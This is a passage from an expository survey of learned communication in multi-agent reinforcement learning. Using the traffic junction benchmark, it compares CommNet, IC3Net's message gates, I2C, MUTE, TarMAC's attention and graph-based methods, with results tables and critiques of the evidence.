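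Better training helped cars a great deal even without messages. *Shapley Q-value* (2019) gave cars the same 3 by 3 vision but no way to send messages. Instead of crediting every car with the whole team's reward, its method estimated each car's own contribution using the Shapley value from game theory, which averages how much a member adds to every group it could join. The cars succeeded in 87 percent of episodes on the hard version, compared with about 78 percent for CommNet, even though their episodes lasted 60 steps instead of 40. Scores from different papers are only roughly comparable, but a gap this large suggests that silent cars can do much better than those of 2016 did. On the standard grid, the same method reached 89 percent, well below the 98 percent of CommNet with an LSTM, so messages still seem to have been useful there.

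### Driving blind

Sukhbaatar and colleagues also varied how far the cars could see. Communication helped more as vision shrank, and CommNet still succeeded about 90 percent of the time when cars could not see each other at all.

Results with blind cars are better evidence that messages matter than the results with 3 by 3 vision. *Learning Individually Inferred Communication for Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2020) found that even one cell of vision gives cars enough time to react, which makes communication trivial, so it made its cars blind. Without messages, they succeeded in 79 percent of episodes on the medium version and 48 percent on the hard one. With messages, the paper's best method reached 98 and 92 percent. The arrival probability on the medium version was only 0.05, so blind cars without messages would presumably have done worse in CommNet's heavier traffic.

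A few cars can rely on habits even when they cannot see one another. In *ACCNet*, Mao, Gong and colleagues (2017) trained four cars that knew only their own location and direction. In one design, the cars drove without exchanging messages. Only their critics communicated, and only during training. A critic is a network that estimates future reward to guide learning, and it is not needed after training. These silent cars failed in 4.96 percent of episodes after the longer of two training periods, although only 73 percent of the training runs converged. Mao and colleagues list failure rates of 10 percent for CommNet, the same as CommNet's result with zero vision, and 100 percent for the discrete model. They caution that the two junctions differ slightly, and four cars are much easier to coordinate than ten.

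Researchers still use both levels of vision. *Decoupling Communication from Policy* uses blind cars and calls communication essential for them. *Learning Multi-Agent Communication with Contrastive Learning* (2023) keeps the 3 by 3 view and describes communication as helpful but not necessary. *SCALE-COMM* (2026) reports success in over 99 percent of episodes on a recent version of the junction, so the standard task now leaves little room for improvement.

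### What the messages meant

Sukhbaatar and colleagues recorded each car's hidden state h and its message to find out what CommNet's cars were communicating. They measured the message as C·h, the state's contribution to other cars. The weights in C can remove information. If a state is (3, 0) and C uses only the second number, the other cars receive nothing, although the sender's state is far from zero.

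When the researchers reduced the recorded vectors to two dimensions to plot them, the hidden states were spread widely, but many of the messages lay close to zero, which means the cars were usually almost silent. Sukhbaatar and colleagues suggest that this is because the cars share a channel and couldn't understand the messages if they all signalled at once. Averaging supports this explanation, since every unnecessary signal blurs the useful ones.

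The remaining messages formed distinct clusters. To interpret three of them, the researchers ran the simulation with only two cars and recorded the messages and locations whenever one car braked. Two clusters each corresponded to one location of the sending car, and the third to a pair of locations. The messages also correlated strongly with the other car braking where this would help avoid a collision. A simple interpretation is that each cluster means "there is a car here", with a different vector for each important place. A map of average message strength fits this interpretation, because each of the four approach roads had one location where the signal was stronger.

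Later experiments found similar patterns with other methods. In *Learning Individually Inferred Communication for Multi-Agent Cooperation*, cars learned when to ask for messages. On the medium grid, they did so mostly while approaching and crossing the junction, and communicated less afterward, when they could simply keep driving. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Graph Convolution Communication* (2020) found that cars braked less after leaving a junction, and suggests that the strength of a message may help a receiver work out where it came from. In *MUTE*, Zuo, Huang and colleagues (2026) first trained cars to communicate freely, then suppressed the messages that contributed least to the team's reward. Keeping about 5 percent of the messages was enough for success close to that of a method with unrestricted communication.

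The CommNet researchers collected messages only when a car braked, so their cluster analysis cannot show how often the same message occurred without anyone braking. A car with 3 by 3 vision may also brake because it sees the other car, so the message and the braking could coincide even if the receiver ignored the message. One NIPS reviewer wrote that the section did little to explain what the agents exchanged.

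### Had the cars learned a right of way?

A map of where CommNet's cars braked showed that cars from the left never yielded to cars from other directions. Neither the reward nor the layout favors cars from the left, so this was a convention the cars developed during training. Mao and colleagues found a different convention in their experiments, in which cars from the left and right always braked to make room for those from above and below.

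These are rights of way in the sense that one group of cars reliably goes first, but they are much narrower than a traffic rule that a person could apply at any junction. CommNet's cars receive their location as a separate on-off input for each grid cell, so what they learn about braking in one cell does not automatically apply to another, let alone to a new road layout.

It is also unclear how much the convention depended on the messages. Cars that know their own locations can learn to yield to cars from the left without communicating. Messages could then spare them from stopping when nobody was coming from the left, as in the earlier two-car example. CommNet's low failure rate and location-specific messages are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it.

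CommNet can at least settle an order through messages alone. In another task in the same paper, the program drew five agents at random from a pool of 500, and each had to pull a different one of five levers. Each agent knew only its own identity number, and no fixed rule for choosing a lever from that number could prevent clashes in every possible group of five. Agents trained by reinforcement learning with CommNet pulled 94 percent of the levers on average, against 59 percent for agents without communication.

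A more direct test at the junction would be to block or alter the messages from cars on the left and see whether the other cars still brake for them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, recommends testing any learned channel in this way, by removing, delaying, corrupting or restricting its messages. Comparing CommNet with independent cars is less informative, because the independent cars trained without a channel and may have learned to drive differently.

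## Learning when to send a message

CommNet's cars sent a message at every time step, even though many of those messages were close to zero. Constant transmission uses up radio bandwidth, and each unnecessary message makes the average that the other cars receive less informative. It would also burden anyone trying to follow the messages. When agents compete, it can reveal information that an agent would benefit from hiding. Amanpreet Singh, Tushar Jain and Sainbayar Sukhbaatar therefore developed IC3Net, which gives each agent a gate, a learned yes-or-no decision about whether to send a message at a given step. They describe it in *Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks*.

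### The gate and the individual reward

IC3Net's agents share one set of weights, and each runs an LSTM. For agent j at time t, hⱼᵗ is the hidden state, sⱼᵗ the LSTM's internal memory, oⱼᵗ the observation and cⱼᵗ the summary of incoming messages. Four equations define the method:

gⱼᵗ⁺¹ = f(hⱼᵗ)

hⱼᵗ⁺¹, sⱼᵗ⁺¹ = LSTM(e(oⱼᵗ) + cⱼᵗ, hⱼᵗ, sⱼᵗ)

cⱼᵗ⁺¹ = 1/(J − 1) · C · Σ gₖᵗ⁺¹ hₖᵗ⁺¹, summed over all agents k other than j

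aⱼᵗ ~ π(hⱼᵗ)

In the first equation, a small network f takes the agent's hidden state as input and sets the gate g to 1 to send a message or 0 to stay silent. In the second, the agent updates its memory from its encoded observation, e(o), and the summary. The third computes this summary by averaging the other agents' hidden states, counting silent agents as zeros, and applying the learned weights C. In the fourth, the agent samples its action.

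An agent with a closed gate still receives messages and counts toward J, the number of agents. Closing gates therefore removes interference but does not strengthen the remaining messages.

Like any discrete choice, the gate has to learn from reward, here through REINFORCE.

IC3Net also replaces CommNet's shared reward with individual ones. If two of ten cars collide while a third waits sensibly at another entrance, a shared reward penalizes the third car's decision to brake as much as the decisions that caused the crash. The agents then need many more episodes to learn that braking was harmless. With individual rewards, only the two cars that collided are penalized for the crash. However, individual rewards penalize a car holding up a queue only for its own delay, not for the delays behind it.

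Individual rewards also allow agents to have conflicting interests, which makes it possible to test whether a gate closes when silence pays.

### The prey that stopped sending messages

Singh and colleagues ran this test on a 5-by-5 grid where predators with limited vision searched for a prey. The prey could not move, but it could send messages, and it was a learning agent that shared the predators' network weights. It earned 0.05 per step until a predator reached it and nothing afterward. Each predator lost 0.05 per step until it reached the prey. After that, the predator's reward depended on the version of the game and on n, the number of predators at the prey.

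| Version | Predator's reward per step at the prey | Predators' gates |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 0.05 × n | Open almost all the time |
| Mixed | 0.05 | Open some of the time |
| Competitive | 0.05 / n | Rarely open |

The prey learned to keep its gate closed in all three versions, since its messages could only help the predators find it. In the cooperative version, it communicated at first and took longer to stop than in the other two. Singh and colleagues attribute this to the prey sharing weights with the predators, which were learning to communicate.

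In the competitive version, predators communicated while searching and stopped once they reached the prey. Sharing information can speed up the search for everyone, but a predator alone at the prey earns 0.05 per step, and that reward halves when a second predator arrives. Singh and colleagues found a similar pattern in a larger search task in the video game StarCraft.

These results show that a gate can learn to follow an agent's interests, but not that it improves teamwork. In the mixed version on a 20-by-20 grid with ten predators, IC3Net finished in 52.4 steps on average and CommNet in 76.5, with a limit of 80. When the researchers kept the individual rewards but forced the gate open, the average was 50.2 steps. The improvement over CommNet therefore came from the rewards, and the learned gate did not help.

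### Individual rewards at the blind junction

The same is true of IC3Net's best-known result, on a traffic junction where cars could not see each other. Singh and colleagues kept the gate open in all their junction experiments because preliminary tests had suggested that cooperative agents almost always benefit from communicating and learn faster when they don't have to train a gate too. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over five training runs.

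| Cars | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages, individual rewards | 29.8 | 3.4 | 35.0 |
| No messages, shared reward | 30.2 | 3.4 | 47.0 |
| CommNet (messages, shared reward) | 93.0 | 54.3 | 50.2 |
| IC3Net (messages, individual rewards, gate open) | 93.0 | 89.3 | 72.4 |

With the gate open, IC3Net differs from CommNet only in its rewards. Its lead of 35 percentage points on the medium junction and 22 on the hard one is therefore evidence that individual rewards help, not that learning when to stay silent does.

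Individual rewards helped only cars that could communicate. For cars that couldn't, individual rewards made no difference on the medium junction and lowered success by 12 points on the hard one. Singh and colleagues suggest that when cars cannot communicate, a shared reward better reflects how the team is doing. On the hard junction, messages raised success by only 3 points with a shared reward but by 37 points with individual rewards. A communication channel can therefore look almost useless because the reward makes it hard to learn to use.

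The size of the lead on the medium junction is less certain. CommNet's 54.3 percent is far below the roughly 90 percent that its inventors reported for blind cars in 2016, and its results varied widely between runs (a standard deviation of 14.2 points). A better-trained CommNet might have narrowed the gap.

### Why the hard junction looked easier

Without messages, cars succeeded about ten times as often on the hard grid as on the medium one. Singh and colleagues attribute this to the hard grid's traffic, which is half as heavy and spread over four junctions. They kept the arrival rate low there because, with eight entry points, even a low rate can make collisions hard to avoid. A single collision fails the episode, so heavier traffic quickly lowers the success rate.

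Later experiments with different arrival rates support this explanation. In *Learning Individually Inferred Communication for Multi-Agent Cooperation*, Ding, Huang and Lu used an average of 0.2 arrivals per step over 40-step episodes on the medium junction and 0.24 over 80-step episodes on the hard one, or about 8 and 19 cars per episode. This time, blind cars without messages did better on the medium junction (79 percent) than on the hard one (48 percent).

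"Medium" and "hard" therefore describe the road layout, and scores from different papers may come from very different traffic. In Ding and colleagues' tests, cars using IC3Net succeeded only 78 percent of the time on the medium junction, slightly less often than cars that did not communicate. They attribute their lower IC3Net scores partly to heavier traffic, but their arrival rate was a quarter of the one Singh and colleagues used.

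### Why gates need a price on messages

When all agents want the same thing and messages are free, they have little incentive to close their gates. *Minimizing Communication while Maximizing Performance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Vijay, Majumdar and colleagues, 2021) showed this with a game in which one of five agents knows a secret that stays the same for 20 steps. A single broadcast is enough to tell the others. With an IC3Net gate, the agent that knew the secret still sent about 64 of a possible 76 messages, and agents with nothing to tell sent 46.

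The researchers then trained the gate on

task reward − λ · number of messages sent

where λ is the price of a message. The informed agent now sent 6.5 messages on average and the others sent none. The agents without the secret earned slightly less than before, 17.1 instead of 18.1 out of a possible 20.

Penalizing messages can also prevent agents from developing a shared code, as happened with the maze speakers that fell nearly silent early in training. Vijay and colleagues addressed this by applying the penalty in only half of the training episodes and telling the agents when it applied. In a predator-prey task with ten agents, the best version succeeded 83 percent of the time while sending messages on about a quarter of the steps. Agents that always communicated succeeded 81 percent of the time, and agents that could not communicate succeeded 14 percent of the time. Larger penalties reduced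 messaging further but usually lowered success a great deal.

Comparing a learned gate with one that opens at random equally often can show whether it has learned when to send. Vijay and colleagues did this in a task where two agents each knew the other's destination. The agents needed 14.8 steps when they always communicated, 16.4 with a learned gate that was open 29 percent of the time, and 22.2 with a random gate that was open 30 percent of the time. With a random gate that was open half the time, they needed only 18.7. Agents can thus adapt to losing many of their messages, and a modest reduction in communication is weak evidence that a gate has learned anything.

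Researchers are still looking for easier ways to set the penalty for sending a message. *ReSCOM* (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the reward in stages so that learning when to communicate interferes less with learning the main task. *Why and Whom to Communicate?* (Lin, Zhang and Zeng, 2026) weighs the benefits of communicating against its drawbacks without a penalty or message limit set by hand.

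### Asking only when the answer matters

In I2C, a method by Ding and colleagues, the receiver decides whether a message is sent. An agent requests a message only if it predicts that the answer will change its action.

During training, a critic estimates the team's future reward for every combination of actions. From these estimates, I2C calculates two sets of probabilities for agent i's actions. P takes agent j's actual action into account, and P′ averages over everything j might do. The effect of j on i is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

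effect = Σ P(a) · log(P(a) / P′(a)), summed over i's actions a

Suppose car B is at the edge of a crossing. If B knows that car A is going, it brakes with probability 0.9. If B doesn't know what A is doing, it brakes with probability 0.5. The effect of A on B is then

0.9 · log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37

Once B has left the crossing, it chooses gas whatever A does, so P and P′ are the same and the effect is zero.

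Calculating the effect requires every agent's observations and actions, which are available only during training. I2C therefore trains a small network to predict from an agent's own observation whether the effect will exceed a threshold. After training, the agent sends a request whenever the network predicts an effect above the threshold, and the other agent replies with its encoded observation.

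Blind cars cannot tell which other cars are nearby, so Ding and colleagues changed I2C's rule for the junction. They measured how much all the incoming messages together changed a car's action probabilities, and each car decided whether to request messages from all the others. They added this rule to TarMAC, a method in which receivers weight incoming messages, and tested each version in 10,000 episodes.

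| Method | Success, medium | Success, hard |
|---|---|---|
| TarMAC | 97.6% | 89.2% |
| TarMAC with I2C | 97.9% | 92.2% |

I2C cut communication by nearly 34 percent in the medium version of the traffic junction task and nearly 37 percent in the hard version, without lowering the success rate. Maps of where the cars communicated are consistent with the reasoning behind the rule. In the hard version, cars requested messages before entering each of the four junctions, but rarely on the roads between them. In the medium version, even cars at the start of their routes requested messages, since a car in front might brake.

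Sending fewer messages can also improve performance by reducing clutter. In another of Ding and colleagues' tasks, seven agents tried to occupy seven landmarks. I2C's agents occupied 6.1 on average, while agents that communicated with every agent they could see occupied 4.7. Agents that communicated about as often as I2C's, but at random, occupied 4.8, so the benefit came from choosing the right messages. Communication among I2C's agents rose above 80 percent of the possible amount early in each episode, when they were choosing targets, and later fell to about 10 percent.

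However, an I2C agent must send a request and receive a reply before it can act. Vijay and colleagues object that real networks may be too slow for this. In IC3Net, by contrast, a message arrives in time for the next step.

### Gates that compare beliefs

Kaman (2026), in *When to Communicate*, argues that gates trained with REINFORCE behave erratically and give no reason for their decisions. In the alternative Kaman proposes, each agent converts its hidden state into a belief b, a set of eight probabilities that add up to 1. The eight categories have no fixed meaning and take shape during training. Agent i communicates with agent j if their beliefs at the previous step differed enough:

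KL(bᵢ ‖ bⱼ) > ε

Kaman tested this rule on IC3Net's mixed predator-prey task. On a 10-by-10 grid, IC3Net's learned gate succeeded 89 percent of the time and the belief gate at most 87 percent. On a 20-by-20 grid with ε = 0.5, the belief gate succeeded 42 percent of the time and IC3Net 31 percent. The average number of steps hardly differed, at 73.8 and 75.3.

The evidence that learned gates are erratic is mixed. Kaman's plots show IC3Net's communication rate fluctuating throughout training, while the belief gate's rate settles at about 0.38. But over all of training, IC3Net's rate varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.146, compared with 0.171 to 0.229 for the belief gate, depending on the threshold. The belief gate's early adjustment may explain some of this difference. Kaman also could not reproduce IC3Net's original result of 52.4 steps on the larger grid, so the belief gate may have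 outperformed a poorly tuned version of IC3Net.

Agent i can apply the rule only if it knows agent j's last belief, so the agents would have to exchange eight numbers at every step just to decide whether to communicate. Kaman also writes that all agents communicate at the first step because their beliefs start out identical, but identical beliefs have a divergence of zero, which under the rule should keep every gate closed.

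In a third task, the belief gate stayed open at every threshold, yet Kaman reports an average reward about 12 points higher than IC3Net's and credits the belief calculation itself. But if the gate never closed, changing the threshold had no effect on the agents, and their rewards still ranged from −218 to −238. The 12-point difference could therefore be due to chance.

### Communicating first and cutting back later

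A gate has to learn when to send messages while the agents are still learning what the messages mean. Singh and colleagues thought that the added choice of whether to communicate contributed to the large variation in IC3Net's StarCraft results. On one search task, its success rate was 64 percent, with a standard deviation of nearly 18 percentage points. Training the agents to communicate first and reducing communication afterward separates the two problems.

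In *Towards True Lossless Sparse Communication in Multi-Agent Systems*, Karten, Tucker and colleagues (2022) first trained blind cars with their gates open, then looked for messages whose removal changed the reward by no more than about 0.001. More than half of the messages sent by IC3Net's cars met this test, on both the easy and the hard junction. The paper's own method trained agents to reconstruct everyone's observations from the messages, which left far fewer useless ones. On the hard junction, its cars could cut messaging to 46 percent of the time without succeeding less often, compared with 63 percent for I2C. Under a stricter limit on messaging, training the gate afterward took about half as long as training everything together.

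MUTE, the method that Zuo and colleagues published in 2026, goes much further. It first trains the agents with unrestricted communication for 2 million steps. It then spends another 500,000 steps learning to estimate the value of each message, which it defines as

value of message i = Q(actions with all messages) − Q(actions if the others had not received message i)

where Q is the team's expected future reward. This differs from I2C's criterion because a misleading message can change an agent's action a great deal and still have a negative value.

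In the last 1.5 million training steps, MUTE pushes messages of below-average value toward zero. A second term in the training objective penalizes agents when their estimates of future reward drift away from those of the original team. This term helps when messages are duplicated. If two cars send the same warning, removing either message alone has no effect, so both have a value of zero, but removing both would lose the warning. The penalty encourages the agents to keep one of them. In a StarCraft test without this term, the win rate fell from about 95 percent to below 30 percent.

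At the blind junction, MUTE's cars succeeded 84 percent of the time on the medium version while sending 2 percent of the possible messages, and 65 percent of the time on the hard version while sending 5 percent. Zuo and colleagues also compared MUTE with learned gates, training every method for the same total number of steps. The table shows win rates, with the share of possible messages sent in parentheses. In the hallway task, four agents must reach the ends of their corridors at the same moment.

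| Task | MUTE | Gate, free messages | Gate, priced messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, 11 units against 1 | 77% (6%) | 89% (93%) | 67% (26%) |
| StarCraft, 3 units against 4 | 81% (23%) | 83% (94%) | 83% (34%) |
| Hallway | 97% (2%) | 100% (98%) | 100% (43%) |

Without a penalty for sending messages, the gates stayed open almost all the time, as Vijay and colleagues had found. Adding a penalty closed them more often but made results on the first StarCraft task much less reliable, with an uncertainty of 28 points around the average win rate, compared with 2 points for MUTE.

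Starting the cutback earlier also lowered the win rate. On that task, MUTE's win rate was 77 percent when its second stage began after 2 million steps, 48 percent when it began after 1 million, and 25 percent when it began after 500,000. The agents evidently needed a working code before they could learn which parts of it to drop.

Even with the best schedule, MUTE won 12 percentage points less often on that task than agents whose gates were nearly always open. Such a loss may be acceptable where bandwidth is very scarce, although the share of messages sent does not measure how many bits each one needs. At a junction, a few avoidable crashes could easily outweigh the benefit of sending fewer messages, because the team's penalty for one collision is 1,000 times the smallest delay penalty for one car in one step.

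## Learning whose message to heed

An IC3Net car's gate opens to all the other cars or to none, so when it opens, the car's message counts as much for a car at a distant junction as for the car about to cross its path. CommNet's averaging has the same weakness, and it also gives each warning less weight as traffic grows.

*TarMAC* (Das, Gervet and colleagues, 2019) lets each receiver weight the messages for itself. It uses attention, a technique common in language and image models, in which a network learns how much each part of its input should count.

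### Signatures, values and queries

In TarMAC, a car broadcasts two lists of numbers. The value, v, carries the content, and the signature, k, indicates which kind of car the content is for. At the next time step, each receiver computes a third list from its own hidden state, the query, q, which indicates what kind of message it needs. The receiver compares its query with every signature by multiplying the matching entries and adding up the products. Car j then gives car i's message the weight

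αⱼᵢ = exp(qⱼ · kᵢ / √d) / Σ exp(qⱼ · kₗ / √d), summed over all senders l

where d is the number of entries in a signature, normally 16. This formula, called a softmax, makes every weight positive and makes the weights add up to 1. The car receives the weighted sum of the values:

cⱼ = Σ αⱼᵢ vᵢ, summed over all senders i

Backpropagation trains all three lists, and the only guide is the task reward. Nobody tells the cars what a signature should mean.

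Suppose car D is approaching a crossing and receives messages from three other cars, each with a two-number signature and a value. A value of 1 pushes the receiver toward braking, and −1 pushes it toward gas. D's query is (3, −1).

| Sender | Situation | Signature | Value | Match / √2 | Weight for D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | About to enter the crossing | (1, 0) | 1 | 2.12 | 0.85 |
| B | Leaving the crossing | (0, 1) | −1 | −0.71 | 0.05 |
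| C | Far away | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |

D receives 0.85 − 0.05 + 0 = 0.80, a clear warning. A plain average of the three values would be zero, because B's message would cancel A's. Now suppose car E is following B out of the crossing and has the query (−1, 3). It gives A a weight of 0.05 and B a weight of 0.85, so the same three messages reach it as −0.80, and it keeps driving. (TarMAC's cars also weight their own message, which the example leaves out.)

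Attention reduces the crowding problem but does not remove it, because a softmax always gives irrelevant cars some weight. If another six distant cars like C join, A's weight for D falls from 0.85 to 0.53, which is still far above the 0.11 D would have in an average of nine.

Despite its full name, Targeted Multi-Agent Communication, the method still sends every message to every car, so attention saves no bandwidth. A sender can aim a message at a type of receiver, such as cars on the west-to-east road, but cannot address one particular car.

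### A second round before acting

TarMAC's cars can also exchange messages more than once between two actions. After the first round, car j combines what it received with its hidden state:

h′ⱼ = tanh(W [cⱼ, hⱼ])

W is a table of learned weights, and tanh squeezes each result into the range −1 to 1. The car then computes a new signature, value and query from h′, and the exchange repeats.

A second round of messages lets cars respond to each other's responses. Suppose car A is coming from the west, B is waiting to cross from the south, and F is directly behind B. In the first round, B learns about A and becomes likely to brake. In the second, B's message can reflect this, so F can brake too. With only one round, F would have to work out from A's message what B will do.

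### Results at the hard junction

Das and colleagues tested the method with cars that could see the 3 by 3 block around them. The table gives success rates in percent, with standard errors over five training runs.

| Cars | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| No communication | 84.9 ± 4.3 | 74.1 ± 3.9 |
| CommNet | 99.7 ± 0.1 | 78.9 ± 3.4 |
| TarMAC, one round | 99.9 ± 0.1 | 84.6 ± 3.2 |
| TarMAC, two rounds | 99.9 ± 0.1 | 97.1 ± 1.6 |

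More than two rounds brought no further gain.

These results give much stronger evidence that a second round of communication helps than that attention does. The second round added 12.5 percentage points, well beyond the uncertainty. One-round TarMAC beat CommNet by 5.7 points, but the standard error of that difference is about 4.7, so it could be due to chance. The comparison also lacks a version of TarMAC that averages its messages, which would have isolated the effect of attention.

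Das and colleagues compared attention with averaging on another task, in which four agents searched a large picture for colored shapes and each saw only a small patch. When all four were looking for red, both methods succeeded 89.5 percent of the time. When two were looking for red, one for green and one for blue, attention succeeded 85.8 percent of the time and averaging 82.4 percent. The gap in the second case is small, but one would expect it there, since giving each agent its own mix of messages helps little when they all need the same information.

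Better training can lift silent cars well above 74.1 percent, as with *Shapley Q-value*. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Graph Convolution Communication* reports 99.1 percent on the hard version for silent cars trained with COMA, a method whose critic estimates how much one car's action helped or hurt the team, compared with that car's other options. When the researchers doubled the arrival rate, these cars still succeeded 99.1 percent of the time, and similar cars with messages reached 99.3 percent. With 3 by 3 vision, messages can make up for a weaker training method, but cars trained well enough hardly need them. For blind cars, however, TarMAC's messages nearly doubled the success rate on the hard version in the tests by Ding and colleagues.

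### How little a car needs to hear

Das and colleagues also varied the length of the value. Shrinking it from 64 numbers to one barely lowered the success rate on the hard junction, and adding a second round of communication helped far more than lengthening the message. They suggest that different ranges of a single real number can represent everything the cars need to convey.

A message with a one-number value can still carry a lot of information. The signature normally has 16 numbers, so the car still broadcasts 17. The signature also affects what receivers learn, because it determines how much each of them takes from the message. And like DIAL's messages before rounding, a single real number can carry far more than one bit.

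The result mainly shows how little information a car needs from the others. After weighting, each car receives the other cars' messages as a single number per round. That can be enough because the car only chooses between gas and brake, and it already knows its own route and position. A number for how dangerous the next cell is would supply most of the information it lacks. A car that had to choose a route or a speed would presumably need more.

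### Do the weights explain the driving?

Maps of the trained cars' behavior on the hard junction show that they braked mostly just before entering a junction. They gave the highest weights to messages from cars on the inner roads, which had passed one junction and were about to reach another. Das and colleagues conclude that the cars learned to attend to the places with the most useful information for avoiding collisions.

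"TarMAC: Targeted Multi-Agent Communication" reports that the number of senders given an attention weight above 0.1 rose with the number of cars on the road (a rank correlation of 0.49). The paper takes this as a sign that TarMAC adapts to the size of the team. But if only cars on the road enter the softmax, equal weights could produce the same pattern. Each car would get a weight of 0.2 with five cars and 0.11 with nine, so all of them would exceed 0.1 and be counted.

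A high weight does not by itself explain why a car brakes. In the example above, D gives C twice the weight it gives B, yet C has no effect because its value is zero. Researchers disagree about how far attention weights can explain any network's output, as *Emergent Communication with Attention* (2023) notes.

Changing a trained agent's attention weights can test whether they show what the agent relies on. *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (2019) did this with an agent that attended to parts of the screen in four video games. Setting every weight below a tenth of the largest to zero did not hurt the agent's scores, so it was not relying on the areas it appeared to ignore.

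The closest test for messages is in *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2021), where four predators hunted a prey. Replacing learned attention with equal weights hurt performance much more when the messages were strings of bits than when they were real numbers. This may be because a sender of real numbers can give an urgent message more influence by sending larger numbers, which it can't do with bits. TarMAC's values are real numbers, so some of the emphasis may be in the values and wouldn't appear in a map of the attention weights.

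The published maps of TarMAC's cars show only where attention went. As with CommNet's cars, altering the messages would test more directly whether they affect what the cars do. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019) proposes a measure based on this kind of test.

### Searching a house

Das and colleagues also tried TarMAC in House3D, a simulator of furnished homes. Four agents started in random places and had to find the fireplace using only a first-person camera view. They succeeded if all four ended up within half a meter of it in 500 steps.

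| Agents | Success rate | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| No communication | 62.1 ± 5.3% | 186.5 |
| Averaged messages | 64.3 ± 2.3% | 101.3 |
| TarMAC | 68.9 ± 1.1% | 82.5 |

In the house, messages and attention together raised the success rate by 6.8 points, compared with 23 at the hard junction. The uncertainty in the silent agents' result is almost as large as the 6.8-point gain, but the agents did become much faster. Many failures in a house probably have nothing to do with missing information, since Das and colleagues mention agents getting stuck against furniture and walls.

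The gain also depends on what the other agents know. In House3D, none of the four agents knew at the start where the fireplace was. In *Interpretation of Emergent Communication in Heterogeneous Collaborative Embodied Agents*, Patel, Wani and colleagues (2021) paired an agent that moved through a realistic 3D home with a helper that could not move but had a map. The moving agent had to find three colored objects in order. Alone, it found 26 percent of them, and random messages made almost no difference. With learned messages, it found 63 or 70 percent, depending on the form of the message. A single agent with its own map also found 70 percent. Each message contained only two numbers. A richer world therefore need not reduce the benefit of communication, as long as one agent knows something that another needs.

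### Cars as a graph

Later methods treat the cars as a graph, in which each car is a point and messages travel along the links between points. Morris, Barrett and Pretorius (2022), in *Universally Expressive Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the earlier methods fit this description too. CommNet links every car to every other with equal weight. IC3Net removes the links from cars with closed gates, and TarMAC keeps all the links but learns their weights. In each round, messages pass once along the links.

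If two agents have identical observations and equivalent places in the graph, they compute the same outputs however many rounds of messages they exchange. Two such drones looking at the same empty field can search different halves only if they choose their actions at random and happen to choose differently. Morris and colleagues prove that giving each agent an identity number or some random input solves this problem. Cars at a junction rarely have it because they know their own locations.

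*Multi-Agent Game Abstraction via Graph Attention Neural Network* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced GA-Comm, a method meant to stop a softmax from giving weight to irrelevant cars. GA-Comm first makes a yes-or-no decision about whether to link each pair of cars, then applies attention only to the links that remain. On the blind hard junction it succeeded 82.3 percent of the time, compared with 70.9 percent for IC3Net and 6.5 percent for CommNet. CommNet's score is questionable, since Singh and colleagues got 50.2 percent from it on the same task.

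Niu, Paleja and Gombolay (2021), in *Multi-Agent Graph-Attention Communication and Teaming*, introduced MAGIC, which can learn a different set of links between agents for each round of communication. They compared it with four earlier methods, including a version of IC3Net that uses TarMAC's attention instead of averaging. Success rates are in percent.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
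| CommNet | 99.3 | 97.2 | 66.7 |
| IC3Net | 97.8 | 96.0 | 85.4 |
| IC3Net with TarMAC's attention | 84.8 | 95.5 | 88.1 |
| GA-Comm | 95.9 | 97.1 | 95.8 |
| MAGIC | 99.9 | 99.9 | 98.0 |

On the hard grid, every method that weights messages beat every method that averages them. On the easy grid, with at most five cars, CommNet, which averages messages, beat two of the three weighting methods, so attention seems to help mainly when there are many cars.

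To speed up training at the junction, Niu and colleagues switched off the part of MAGIC that chooses links and let all cars communicate. MAGIC's lead there must therefore come from how it processes the messages or from other details of the network. In a simulated football task where they did test the choice of links, it raised the success rate from 91 to 98 percent.

The gains from newer methods are mostly in training speed. Liu and Li (2025), in *HYGMA*, group agents whose recent histories are similar and let them share information within the group. On the medium junction, their cars succeeded 99.2 percent of the time and took 569 training epochs to approach their final level, compared with 819 for MAGIC. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HySTAR*, combine attention across all cars with a new way of dividing credit among them during training. They report 99.9 percent after 558 epochs,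 a difference from HYGMA well within the variation between runs. Neither paper includes the hard junction, the only one of the three where MAGIC left much room for improvement.

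## Cars that learn separately

CommNet, IC3Net and TarMAC train one set of weights for all cars and pass gradients from car to car. A single company could do this with its own fleet in a simulator. Competing carmakers probably wouldn't, because they would have to open their driving software to each other. Their cars would need to learn a code with separate weights and without each other's gradients, and RIAL failed under those conditions with four prisoners.

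Lin, Huh and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders*, made this easier by training the messages without the reward. Each agent learns to compress what it sees and broadcasts the compressed version, so the messages carry information before any agent has learned to use them.

### Messages that describe the sender's view

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after squeezing it through a narrow middle layer. In the method of Lin and colleagues, an agent first turns its view o into a list of features, φ(o). An encoder compresses these into a short string of discrete symbols, which is the message. A decoder then tries to rebuild the features from the message alone, and training reduces the squared error

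loss = ‖φ(o) − φ̂(o)‖²

where φ̂(o) is the decoder's reconstruction. The other agents receive the message one step later. Each feeds it into its own policy network, which learns from reward how to respond. No gradient passes between agents.

Suppose a car's view has a single feature, which is 1 if the road ahead is blocked and 0 if it is clear, each half the time. If the car always sends the same symbol, the decoder's best guess is 0.5, for an average loss of 0.25. If the car sends one symbol for "blocked" and another for "clear", the loss falls to zero. The car can learn to do this even if no other car uses its messages.

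This removes half of the joint exploration problem. The symbols soon depend on what the sender sees, so a listener can get more reward by using them. The listener only has to learn what a fairly stable signal means, which is much like learning to read any other sensor.

### Results in three tasks

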